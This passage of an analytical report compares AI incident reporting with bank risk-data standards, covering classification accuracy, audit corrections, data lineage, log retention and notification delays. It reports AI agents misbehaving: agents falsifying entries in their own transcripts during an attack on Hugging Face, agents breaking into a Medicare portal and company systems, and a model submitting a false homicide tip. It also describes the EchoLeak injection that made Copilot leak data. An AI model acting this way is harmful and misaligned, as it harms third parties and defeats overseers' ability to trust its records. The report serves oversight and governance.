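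One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families were wrongly accused of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. YouTube also reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. Editors may see a danger to society in this without being able to name anyone who was harmed.

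Compulsory reporting would not supply all the missing facts. Paeth and colleagues note that a developer's logs may be inadequate or destroyed, and that customers may have modified the system.

The developers of the CSET taxonomy of harm repeatedly refined its definitions and examples. This reduced disagreement between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators brought different cultural and personal experiences to the work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) also found that people classify the same incidents differently, and recommended regular audits of the databases.

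The GMF taxonomy of causes marks each label as "known" or "potential". This lets editors show when a first label is uncertain, and upgrade or downgrade it as evidence arrives.

### How well do language models agree with people?

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's cases. In April 2025, the AI Incident Database reported that, in spot-checks, the tracker's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20 percent of incidents, and by much more in a few. The tracker stores a short reason for every label, so people can usually work out what went wrong.

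But people also disagree about severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with labels that two experts had agreed on after classifying ten incidents independently and discussing their differences. Before that discussion, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act was 0.56.

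Several models did at least as well as the experts' baseline on severity, but four of the eight agreed with the experts on the EU risk levels less than they would have by chance. After the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies they tested. They had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents, so the model may do less well on others.

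MIT then planned to reclassify the whole database with an updated model and instructions. This is a sensible correction, but it could change the severity figures for past years even though the incidents have not changed. Anyone comparing an old chart with a new one would need to know which model classified the incidents in each.

Two other comparisons used more cases or more raters. Mengesha and colleagues asked people and a model whether incidents matched their monitoring questions. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 incidents from AIAAIC, asking it what people had done to repair the harm and who was involved.

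| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| Match incidents to a question about self-driving cars | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Match incidents to a question about chatbots and self-harm | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Identify the action that people took to repair the harm | 93% | 87% |
| Identify who was involved | 90% | 79% |

The first two rows adjust for agreement by chance and the last two do not, so the decimals and percentages are not comparable. Mengesha and colleagues also had only three or four human raters for each question. Their model did worse on one part of the first task, deciding whether a self-driving car incident involved the relevant harm. Its agreement with people there was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people.

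A program can also be accurate on average but nearly always wrong in one category. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly security flaws, by type of risk. They estimated the models' accuracy partly from 1,200 cases that a human reviewer judged before seeing the models' answers. Of the incidents that the models labelled as prompt injection (malicious instructions that hijack a language model), 93 percent belonged there. For weaknesses in "vectors and embeddings", the numerical form in which AI systems store and search text, the figure was 13 percent, so most of a raw count in that category would be mistakes.

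### Correcting a total with an audited sample

If we know how often a company mislabels incidents, we can correct its total without rereading every case. We need two figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly serious incidents that the company labels as serious. Specificity is the share of other incidents that it correctly labels as not serious. If *p* is the true share of serious incidents, the company will on average report:

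*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first part covers the serious incidents that the company recognised, and the second covers the minor ones that it mistook for serious.

Suppose companies A and B each have 1,000 incidents, of which 10 percent are truly serious. Both have a specificity of 98 percent, but A's sensitivity is 90 percent and B's is 60 percent.

| | Company A | Company B |
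|---|---|---|
| Truly serious incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Serious incidents labelled as serious | 90 | 60 |
| Minor incidents labelled as serious | 18 | 18 |
| Total reported as serious | 108 (10.8%) | 78 (7.8%) |

B appears to have 28 percent fewer serious incidents than A, although they have the same number. A's total is close to the truth partly by luck, because its ten missed incidents offset some of the 18 false ones.

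Overrides could cause the whole difference. B's engineers might label incidents exactly as A's do, but its managers might then downgrade 30 of the 90 serious incidents the engineers had recognised, reducing the count from 108 to 78. If the managers had instead corrected the 18 false labels, the count would have fallen to 90 and the register would have become more accurate. A fall in the count after a review is therefore not by itself evidence of manipulation.

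Auditors can tell these cases apart. Suppose they classify a random sample of 500 of B's incidents from the previous year without seeing B's labels. They find 50 serious incidents, of which B had labelled 30 as serious, and 450 others, of which B had labelled 441 as not serious. B's sensitivity is therefore about 60 percent and its specificity about 98 percent.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers. They reverse it with a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

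true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For B, this gives (0.078 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.058 ÷ 0.58, or 10 percent. For A, with its own error rates, it gives 0.088 ÷ 0.88, which is also 10 percent.

The result for B is less precise than it looks, because the auditors saw only 50 serious incidents. Lee and colleagues' method for measuring uncertainty gives a 95 percent range of about 6 to 15 percent. If the auditors had checked 500 of the current year's incidents instead, they could have estimated the true share directly, to within about three percentage points. The correction mainly saves work when one audit can serve for several years, which is possible only if B doesn't change how it labels incidents in that time.

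Small or unrepresentative audits can make the correction useless. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction reduced an apparent difference between two test conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The audit covered only 48 cases for each condition, so the true difference could have been zero.

The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If a third company recognised only 10 percent of its serious incidents, it would report 2.8 percent as serious. Auditors who put its specificity at 99 percent instead of 98 would calculate a true share of 20 percent. At 97 percent, they would get a negative number.

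If a company reports no serious incidents, the correction cannot recover the true share. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a set of results where an automated check on AI agents had flagged nothing. Someone then has to review the unflagged cases to find the true share.

An authority that receives only serious incidents can check whether those incidents really were serious, but it does not receive the 40 that B missed. To measure sensitivity, its auditors would need access to incidents that B had graded as minor.

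The "true" share is also only the share the auditors would call serious. Since MIT's two experts agreed so little on severity, different auditors could easily reach different figures for the same company. An authority comparing A and B should have the same panel audit both, or at least give separate panels the same detailed rules.

### Keeping the first label

Companies could make such audits easier by adding each new label to an incident's record without deleting the old one. For the deleted shipping records, the entries might be:

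| Date | Field | Old label | New label | Author | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Severity | None | Severe | Engineer on call | Agent deleted 40,000 customer records |
| 4 March | Severity | Severe | Moderate | Head of safety team | Backup restored all but 300 records |
| 6 March | Status under EU law | None | Not reportable | Company lawyer | Damage below the Act's threshold |

This is similar to the rating history that banks must keep, but it adds a separate field for the legal decision. The company should also record changes to the underlying facts, such as the number of customers affected, since these can alter a grade indirectly.

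Patterns in these records may help an auditor decide which changes to examine. If 45 of a company's 50 changes lowered the severity, and most came from managers of the product involved, the reasons for those changes would deserve a closer look. According to Tasche, some banks allow only overrides that make a borrower's rating worse. An equivalent rule would be too strict for AI incidents, because first reports may well exaggerate the harm. A company could instead let anyone raise a severity grade but require approval from outside the product team to lower one.

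The main objection to a permanent record of overrides is that it discourages honest revision. An engineer may leave a wrong label alone if changing it would draw attention to her mistake. A lawyer may worry that a plaintiff will treat the original "severe" label as an admission. Staff might then agree on a label in conversation before anyone enters it, and the register would show no overrides.

Companies can reduce this risk by making revision routine. Banks have to refresh their ratings of corporate borrowers at least once a year, so a changed rating doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did something wrong. An AI company could mark every first label as provisional and offer "new facts" as a standard reason for changing it. Authorities should avoid penalising a high override rate, because the easiest way to lower it is to stop correcting mistakes. The ECB expects banks to tell senior management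 when they exceed a validation threshold. This is a better model because it leads people to investigate.

None of this would remove the fear of lawsuits, and no record can show a label that staff agreed on in private. A random audit could still find the resulting errors, because auditors compare the final label with the evidence. On balance, companies should keep the first label. If they delete it, an honest correction will look the same as a self-serving override, and whoever made the correction will be unable to prove it was honest.

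## Can an incident figure be traced back to the original records?

An auditor can trace how an incident was classified if the company keeps every label it has given that incident. Tracing a total is harder, because people and programs have copied, converted and combined many records to produce it. Banks have spent years trying to document this history, known as data lineage.

### From a trade to the board report

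Suppose a bank's board reads that the bank could lose €305 million if a shipping group failed. Part of the figure comes from a swap (a contract to exchange interest payments) between the bank's Singapore subsidiary and one of the group's companies.

| Step | What happens | Figure afterwards | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The Singapore system stores the swap and its current value to the bank | $12 million | A colleague checks the terms against the customer's copy |
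| Copying | A program sends the day's records to the group's central store | $12 million | Both systems compare the number of records and their total value |
| Conversion | A program converts dollars to euros at 0.90 | €10.8 million | Another program checks the exchange rate |
| Collateral | A program subtracts €3.8 million of collateral | €7 million | Staff compare the collateral with the custodian's records |
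| Aggregation | A program adds €293 million lent to the rest of the shipping group | €300 million | Staff reconcile the loans with the accounts |
| Manual adjustment | An analyst adds a €5 million loan that missed the overnight copy | €305 million | A second person approves the change, and the bank keeps the reason |
| Report | An employee puts the figure in the board report | €305 million | Someone compares the report with the system |

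If a director doubts the figure, staff can work back from the last row to the first. They might find that the customer had already taken back its collateral, so the exposure should have been €308.8 million. They could then look for every other report that used the same collateral record.

The ECB expects controls like these from the systems where staff first enter data through to the final reports, with automation where appropriate. For manual workarounds, it suggests approval by a second person and an audit trail of changes and overrides. The bank should keep these safeguards until it has moved every step that materially affects data quality into a controlled computer system.

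### How much detail is enough?

The ECB's 2024 guide calls for complete, up-to-date lineage at the level of the "data attribute", which in practice often means a column in a table. For example, a bank would have to document that it calculates "net exposure" by multiplying "market value" by the exchange rate and subtracting "collateral held". A diagram with an arrow from "Singapore" to "group risk system" would not be enough.

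This applies only to a bank's main risk indicators and the data that directly or significantly affects them, but it can still be a lot of work. A bank with 100 indicators, each using 20 pieces of data that go through five steps, could have 10,000 steps to document. The number would be lower if the indicators shared data, but then an error in that data could affect many indicators.

Banks were unsure how detailed data lineage had to be. The ECB's *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation* (2024) counted 308 comments on the draft guide, and respondents wanted clarification on this among other points.

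To explain a particular figure, the bank must keep the data it used on the day and a log of any changes, as well as a map of columns. The map shows that the bank subtracts collateral, but not that it subtracted €3.8 million on 31 March.

### Why banks still find lineage hard

In its January 2026 newsletter, the Basel Committee blamed old systems, data scattered across many places and lineage that keeps changing. If the Singapore subsidiary buys a new trading system whose "collateral" column includes bonds as well as cash, the old lineage map will be wrong from the first day. Someone has to notice the change and find every calculation that depends on the column.

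Banks also struggle to find suitable software, and identifying and maintaining lineage takes a lot of staff time and money. The Basel Committee suggested that showing managers the business benefits, such as lower costs, can help secure investment in automated tools. Many banks hope that AI will map their data flows, but in 2023 the Committee found that many still lacked the good data they would need before starting such a project.

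Some of the Committee's 2023 case studies describe partial solutions. The bank with a group-wide data dictionary also kept an inventory of its most important data and had written agreements on data delivery between data owners and the people who produced reports. Another bank named an owner for data at each stage. Anyone unsure what a figure meant could ask its owner, who was also responsible for fixing problems.

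The bank that learned to combine its subsidiaries' individual transactions began by listing its reporting processes and looking for bottlenecks. It had to pay for technology that could handle the volume and develop definitions that worked for both the group and each subsidiary. Head office could not have regrouped the transactions to answer a new question if it had only a total from each subsidiary.

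These measures are sensible, but the case studies don't report how many errors the banks made before and after adopting them. The case studies are therefore better evidence that such projects are feasible than of how much the projects improve the figures.

### The same trail for an AI incident

If the freight company that lost 40,000 shipping records had built the agent itself, using a model rented through a cloud provider, four sets of records would connect the deletion to an authority's yearly total.

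| Record | Who keeps it | Identifiers it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The freight company, with parts at the cloud provider and the model developer | Agent and session, exact model and version, tools and their versions, time of each action, cloud request number |
| Internal ticket | The freight company | Ticket number, sessions involved, when the incident began and when staff noticed it |
| Incident report | The authority | Report number, ticket number, developer, deployer, model and version, tools involved, related reports |
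| Yearly total | The authority | Report numbers included, version of the definition, date of the count |

Without the exact model version, an analyst could not tell whether two incidents involved the same model or an updated one. Times need a time zone, because a deletion at 11.30 p.m. in New York on 31 December happened on 1 January in London and could be counted in a different year. A standard code for the deployer, such as the Legal Entity Identifier used in finance, would stop one company from appearing under three spellings.

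The last step, from reports to a total, also needs a record. Suppose an authority receives 52 reports in a year. Nine are updates to earlier reports, four describe events that another company had already reported, and two do not meet the definition. That leaves a total of 37. If the authority keeps a list of the 15 excluded reports and the reason for each exclusion, an auditor can check the total without redoing the whole count.

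Existing and proposed forms collect different identifiers. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form focuses on the product, with fields for its EU database number and its software and firmware versions. The OECD's form focuses more on how people used the system and whether several systems interacted. Sidhu and colleagues propose that the authority number each initial report and that the company quote this number in every update. Companies would also mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

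### Where the trail breaks

None of the three companies can see the whole incident. The freight company knows what happened to its database but may not have the model's full reasoning or know about a recent change to the model. The cloud provider can probably identify the account that sent the requests but may not know that anything went wrong. The developer knows how it trained the model but may not know which business was using it.

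Sidhu and colleagues looked for ways to bridge this gap in the public safety frameworks of 11 AI companies. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly described "downstream attribution", ways to trace what happens when others use their products. NVIDIA uses a watermark that identifies text or images as AI-generated, and Microsoft offers customers tools to monitor their own applications. Neither method would give the freight company and its suppliers a common reference for the deletion. The other companies may have unpublished internal methods.

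Many incidents are also reported without any link to a log. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If a customer phones to report a missing delivery, someone has to work out which agent session was responsible. OpenAI addresses this for its own products by letting users include a conversation number when they report a problem.

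A request number passed from company to company would help in the same way. If the freight company, cloud provider and developer all stored it, investigators could match their records. This becomes harder when several agents share a task, because the agent that deleted the records may have acted on a message from another agent. GovAI recommends that governments require more reliable attribution of actions to agents and specify which data frontier developers must preserve.

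### What investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what someone would need to find the cause of an incident:

- **Activity logs:** what went into and came out of each part of the agent, including the model's reasoning, with times and identifiers
- **System documentation and access:** how the developer trained the model, what changed between versions and, in serious cases, access to the same version for a reconstruction
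- **Tool information:** which tools the agent had, what they allowed it to do and any errors that occurred

They would include only some of this in the incident report: the exact model and system version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. The developer and deployer would keep the rest in case investigators asked for it.

Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public sources that Copilot's safeguards had failed to catch the instructions, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish them from the user's own or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. Logs might settle this, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect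 how it reached its decision.

Public databases lack nearly all of this information because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. For example, the AI Incident Database lists "distributional bias" (broadly, a problem with the range of data behind the system) as the cause of a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks. With the developer's records, an investigator might find a more specific cause, such as poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers.

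### How far public sources can take the trail

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, show that a public database can still document its own figures carefully. Their registry has 487 records of failures, attacks and security flaws involving AI agents. Every record must have:

- a link to a source that the researchers were able to retrieve
- a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event or flaw
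- a permanent identifier, which they never give to another record
- an explicit "unknown" wherever the source does not supply a fact

The search covered 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. A list of which candidates went into each record, and why, lets another researcher check the merges. The statistics all exclude a further 52 leads that had no retrievable support.

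This makes the totals much easier to interpret. Real harm occurred in 184 of the 487 records, or 38 percent. That percentage is not a reliable measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends mostly on how many researchers' demonstrations and disclosures of security flaws the registry includes. Those make up 285 of the records, and only five of them involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202.

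However, a figure can be traced only as far as the published source. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves that someone made a claim, not that every detail is true. The sources did not establish what access the agent had to tools in any of the 487 cases, and 390 records have no information on whether safeguards worked. A bank with the same problem could trace its exposure to a newspaper article about a trade but not to the trade itself.

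A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review does not measure how often two people would independently agree. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. They kept the quotations and merge decisions, so readers can check whether the conflict affected the results.

### The evidence from the Hugging Face attack

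The outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face had far better evidence. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board.

The investigators began with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Any count based on these would have depended on OpenAI's choice of search terms. After the investigators pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had.

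The researchers tested how complete their evidence was by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Because most transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts recorded slightly more than 90 percent of that activity. An authority could test its yearly total the same way, by picking incidents at random and looking for the original logs.

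The evidence had several other weaknesses:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate these, and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.
- Agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
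- They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and restricted after the incident, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

Banks rarely face the problem of falsified entries like these, because a swap can't edit its own records as an AI agent can. Companies need to keep logs where neither the agent nor the people under investigation can change them.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had AI agents do much of the analysis. The investigators later found errors they had missed for some time, and expected that others remained. A figure such as "about 700 agents" can be traced back to detailed logs, but it probably depends in part on judgements made by software that the investigators considered unreliable. They could at least record which program made each judgement and check a sample by hand.

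OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, none of which asked how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs, which could take weeks or months. Investigators would need training records to do this, as well as transcripts of the attack.

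### Privacy and trade secrets

Keeping all this evidence puts privacy and commercial secrets at risk. An agent that manages someone's email may log private messages from people who never agreed to use it. If a company stores these logs for years, thieves could steal more data and staff have more opportunity to pry. Logs can also reveal a developer's instructions to its model and other commercial secrets. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited Wijk and colleagues to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100.

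Companies can better protect privacy by deleting most logs quickly. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They recommend a similar approach, with longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money. But if the freight company took six weeks to notice its missing records, a supplier with a 30-day limit would already have deleted its evidence. Some approved customers have agreements under which the supplier stores nothing by default, so a thorough investigation may be impossible unless the customer kept its own logs.

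Controlled access is a better way to protect trade secrets. Investigators can examine sensitive material at the company's offices, as Wijk and colleagues did, or through a secure connection, and publish only their conclusions. The public then has to trust the investigators, and the company may have a say in what they publish. OpenAI, for example, could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the basic terms of their work. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

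Pseudonymous identifiers hide names while keeping records linked. An authority might call the freight company "D-318" in every report and keep the key in a separate file. Analysts could see that D-318 had four incidents without knowing which company it was, though a competitor might guess from the dates and the type of business. Using a new code for each report would hide the company better, but only the authority could then link the four incidents. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

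Companies could reasonably keep identifiers, such as a model version, request number and time, for years, because these usually reveal much less than a conversation. They could delete conversation logs after a month or two unless someone opened an incident ticket, in which case they would keep the relevant logs until the investigation ended. Some evidence would still disappear before anyone noticed a problem, but companies would not have to store every user's conversations indefinitely.

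## Can organisations report quickly and accurately during a crisis?

Tracing a figure back to its source takes time, and organisations have little time in a crisis. A bank that can explain every number in its monthly report may still be unable to tell its directors by the next day how much the bank would lose if a particular client failed. AI developers had a similar difficulty in 2026. Some took weeks to notice what their agents had done, and one of them then took another month to tell the affected organisation.

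### Why a crisis is a harder test

In an ordinary month, a bank's staff know what they must report. If one subsidiary's system leaves out a type of loan, an analyst can add the missing figures by hand, because she knows about the gap and has time to fill it. In a crisis, managers and supervisors ask new questions and want updated answers much more often. The Basel Committee found that such requests strained banks' computer systems, and that some banks had to redesign or simplify their internal processes to cope.

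Manual work is the first part of reporting to fail in a crisis. Suppose four analysts need two days to compile a report by hand, or eight days of work. They can easily do this once a month. If the board wants the report every working day, the work rises to about 168 days a month, but the analysts can supply only 84. They will have to skip checks, leave out data or borrow colleagues who are also busy.

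When supervisors asked for detailed figures at short notice, some banks went back to compiling reports by hand. The Basel Committee warned that these banks might not be able to keep this up through a long period of stress.

Under BCBS 239, supervisors nevertheless expect a bank's most important reports to be available "within a very short period of time" during a crisis, and some figures within the day. The Basel Committee lists unauthorised access to a bank's systems as a time-critical indicator. Most of the AI incidents that worried governments in 2026 were also cases of unauthorised access.

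### Trading accuracy for speed

Paragraph 22 of BCBS 239 allows banks to sacrifice one principle for another only in exceptional circumstances, and no trade-off may materially affect a decision about risk. Banks should have a policy for making trade-offs and be able to explain how the trade-offs affect their decisions, with numbers where possible.

For example, a war breaks out and a bank's board asks how much the bank has lent in the region. After 24 hours, staff can account for €4.1 billion, but one subsidiary keeps its loans in spreadsheets and has not replied. A week later, staff have the full figure of €4.6 billion, so the first answer was about 11 percent too low.

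If the bank's limit for the region is €6 billion, the early figure was good enough, because the board would have made the same decision with either number. If the limit is €4.5 billion, the early figure was too low to show a breach. The staff could not have known on the first day whether the error would matter, but they knew the figure left out a subsidiary. If they had said so and given a rough upper estimate of its loans, the board could have stopped new lending until the rest of the data arrived.

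An early figure is therefore much more useful with a note of what it leaves out. The Basel Committee also expects senior managers to decide in advance how accurate figures must be in a crisis, since they are unlikely to discuss this calmly once a crisis has begun.

AI developers also have to trade off speed against accuracy. Anthropic used an AI-assisted search to find the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July 2026. It chose this method partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

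Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had an AI model review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Publishing in July was probably the right choice, because the three organisations and the public learned of the problem weeks earlier than if Anthropic had waited for the larger search. But the count of three was not final, and by September it was out of date.

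### The pandemic, Archegos and Ukraine

Three shocks between 2020 and 2022 tested banks' reporting in different ways. In the pandemic, for example, banks needed to know which borrowers had lost their income. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they needed to find loans and trades connected to Russia, including those with customers based elsewhere.

The third was the collapse of Archegos Capital Management, a private firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It had used contracts with several banks to make very large bets on a few companies' shares. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay what it owed, and the banks lost more than $10 billion between them. A bank's exposure to a client like this can change within hours, so monthly or even weekly figures are of little use.

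The Basel Committee reported the lessons of these events together, so its findings do not show which caused banks the most trouble. Many banks still struggled to produce timely, accurate and complete reports under stress. One bank had mainly collected totals for the whole group, and only realised during these events that it needed quick access to information on its exposure to individual counterparties. Large banks had discovered the same need in 2008.

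Other banks responded by collecting individual transactions from their subsidiaries instead of totals. One bank, which concentrated on counterparty risk, set and strictly enforced standards for passing data between systems. It also built software to correct missing or wrong figures under a documented process. A committee at the bank meets solely to oversee the data and its measurement, and passes serious problems to the chief risk officer. The Basel Committee presents this as sound practice but gives no figures for how much faster or more accurate the bank's reporting became.

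Faster data would not have prevented all the losses. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on Archegos, and the lawyers it hired to investigate concluded that its staff had identified the risks but failed to deal with them. Better totals might not have prevented UBS's losses in 2007 either.

During the pandemic, supervisors collected data from banks more often and could see almost in real time how quickly and accurately each bank responded. This mostly confirmed problems they already knew about, though it may also have contributed to the lower timeliness scores of 2022.

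### What supervisors learned from fire drills

Supervisors can test how a bank copes before a crisis happens by running a fire drill, in which they request data without warning or simulate a crisis, and see what the bank can produce. Under BCBS 239, supervisors can ask for figures on a selected risk within a short deadline, and should test banks both in ordinary conditions and under stress, including a sudden jump in business. Banks should also routinely test themselves.

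A supervisor might ask a bank on Tuesday morning to report its exposure to airlines by noon on Wednesday. The supervisor can then check how long the figure took to produce, which subsidiaries it covers and how many people worked on it overnight. Over the next fortnight, the bank can recalculate the figure more carefully and compare the two to measure how much accuracy it loses when it hurries. It can hardly learn this from its ordinary reports.

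Some banks told supervisors that regular drills helped them decide how to balance speed, accuracy and completeness. Banks also used drills to see where staff departed from the plan and which improvised methods worked. In 2026 the Basel Committee again recommended producing unplanned reports "during good times".

The evidence for fire drills is mainly the opinion of participants. The Committee has not published results showing that banks that held drills did better in a later crisis. A bank may also do well in a drill because it assigns its best people to it for two days, which it could not do for two months. Longer drills, or drills with several questions at once, would be more realistic but would take staff away from other work.

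An authority could test AI developers in the same way. It might give a developer 48 hours to list every time in the past six months that one of its agents submitted a form to a government website. In mid-September 2026, a complete answer from Anthropic would have included the visa applications and a false tip to the Philadelphia police that the company had not yet discovered.

### Four dates in an AI incident

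A report can be late for different reasons, and it is easier to tell them apart if the register keeps four dates:

- **Occurrence:** when the event happened
- **Detection:** when someone at the organisation first noticed it
- **Classification:** when the organisation decided what kind of event it was and how serious
- **Notification:** when the organisation told an authority or the people affected

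Slow detection usually means that monitoring was poor or that the event was hard to spot. If classification takes a long time, the evidence or the definition may be unclear. Once a company has decided that an event is reportable, any further delay depends mostly on its managers and lawyers.

Hoefer sees "at least three different clocks" in the Philadelphia case. People who start counting from different dates can easily disagree about how late a company was, even when they agree on all the facts.

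### Three delays in 2026

At 11.27 p.m. on 18 July, the false tip reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In the tip, it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description in the case. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

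Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that on 28 September it had discovered that one of its AI models had submitted a false homicide tip to their website. It notified them on 7 October and published an account two days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". No detective saw the tip because it had gone to spam, and Anthropic told the police that it had stopped the testing process once it uncovered the incident, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*.

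Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That description is fair, but Anthropic could not have known this in July, and the spam filter did more to limit the impact than Anthropic's own safeguards did.

OpenAI's case in Australia began on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released to parliament. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

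OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

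Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) put OpenAI's delay at nearly three months, while Fischer and Presta put it at one month. Both are right, because Fortune counted from the breach, and Fischer and Presta counted from its discovery.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better. According to Fischer and Presta, the company had waited to complete its internal investigation and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

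OpenAI had in effect given up speed for accuracy, which was the wrong choice by the standard of paragraph 22. Services Australia needed to know only that its portal had a flaw and roughly where. The flaw was still there in September, so other attackers could have used it for about a month while OpenAI's investigators worked on details that the agency could have received later.

Less is known about the third case, in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. That figure does not show how long Google took to learn of the intrusions, why it waited or when the three companies found out. The delay would be much easier to defend if Google told the companies at once and kept quiet in public while they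 repaired their systems.

### What a deadline from discovery would have caught

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 18 July | 19 June |
| Detection | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Notification | 7 October | 10 September |
| Occurrence to detection | 72 days | Up to 54 days |
| Detection to notification | 9 days | At least 29 days |

These dates are enough to test the two main deadlines in American state laws, 15 days and 72 hours from discovery, though they do not show when either company classified its incident. The test is only an illustration, because neither incident clearly met those laws' definition.

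Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline with six days to spare, while OpenAI would have missed it by at least 14 days. Both would have missed a 72-hour deadline, Anthropic by six days and OpenAI by at least 26. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia within 72 hours, the agency would have heard about the breach 57 days after it happened instead of 83.

A reporting deadline would have made very little difference in Philadelphia. Nearly 90 percent of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so even a strict 72-hour limit would have reduced the total only from 81 days to 75. In the Gemini case, a deadline might have got the news to an authority sooner, depending on when Google found out, but the authority would not necessarily have told the public.

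A deadline that starts at discovery can also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. A developer that reviews its logs once a year and reports within three days of each review will always be on time. But a deadline that starts at occurrence would be unreasonable, because nobody can report an event they have not noticed. It is better to set the deadline from discovery and address slow detection separately, through monitoring requirements. An authority that records the dates of both occurrence and discovery can at least see which companies regularly take months to find their incidents.

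Authorities would also have to decide what counts as discovery. An automated monitor might flag a transcript on Monday, an engineer might read it on Thursday, and a manager might accept a week later that the agent had broken into something. A company could in good faith report any of these as the discovery date.

The Medicare case shows that the recipient can cause delays too. Under BCBS 239, supervisors should expect banks to check periodically that the right people receive reports on time. An authority that collects urgent AI reports needs someone to read them at night and at weekends, and developers need to know where to send them before an incident.

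### Early notice, update and final report

OpenAI might have written sooner if it could have sent a short, incomplete notice without having to defend every detail. Staged reporting allows this, because the organisation first reports that something has happened, then sends an update, and explains the cause in a final report.

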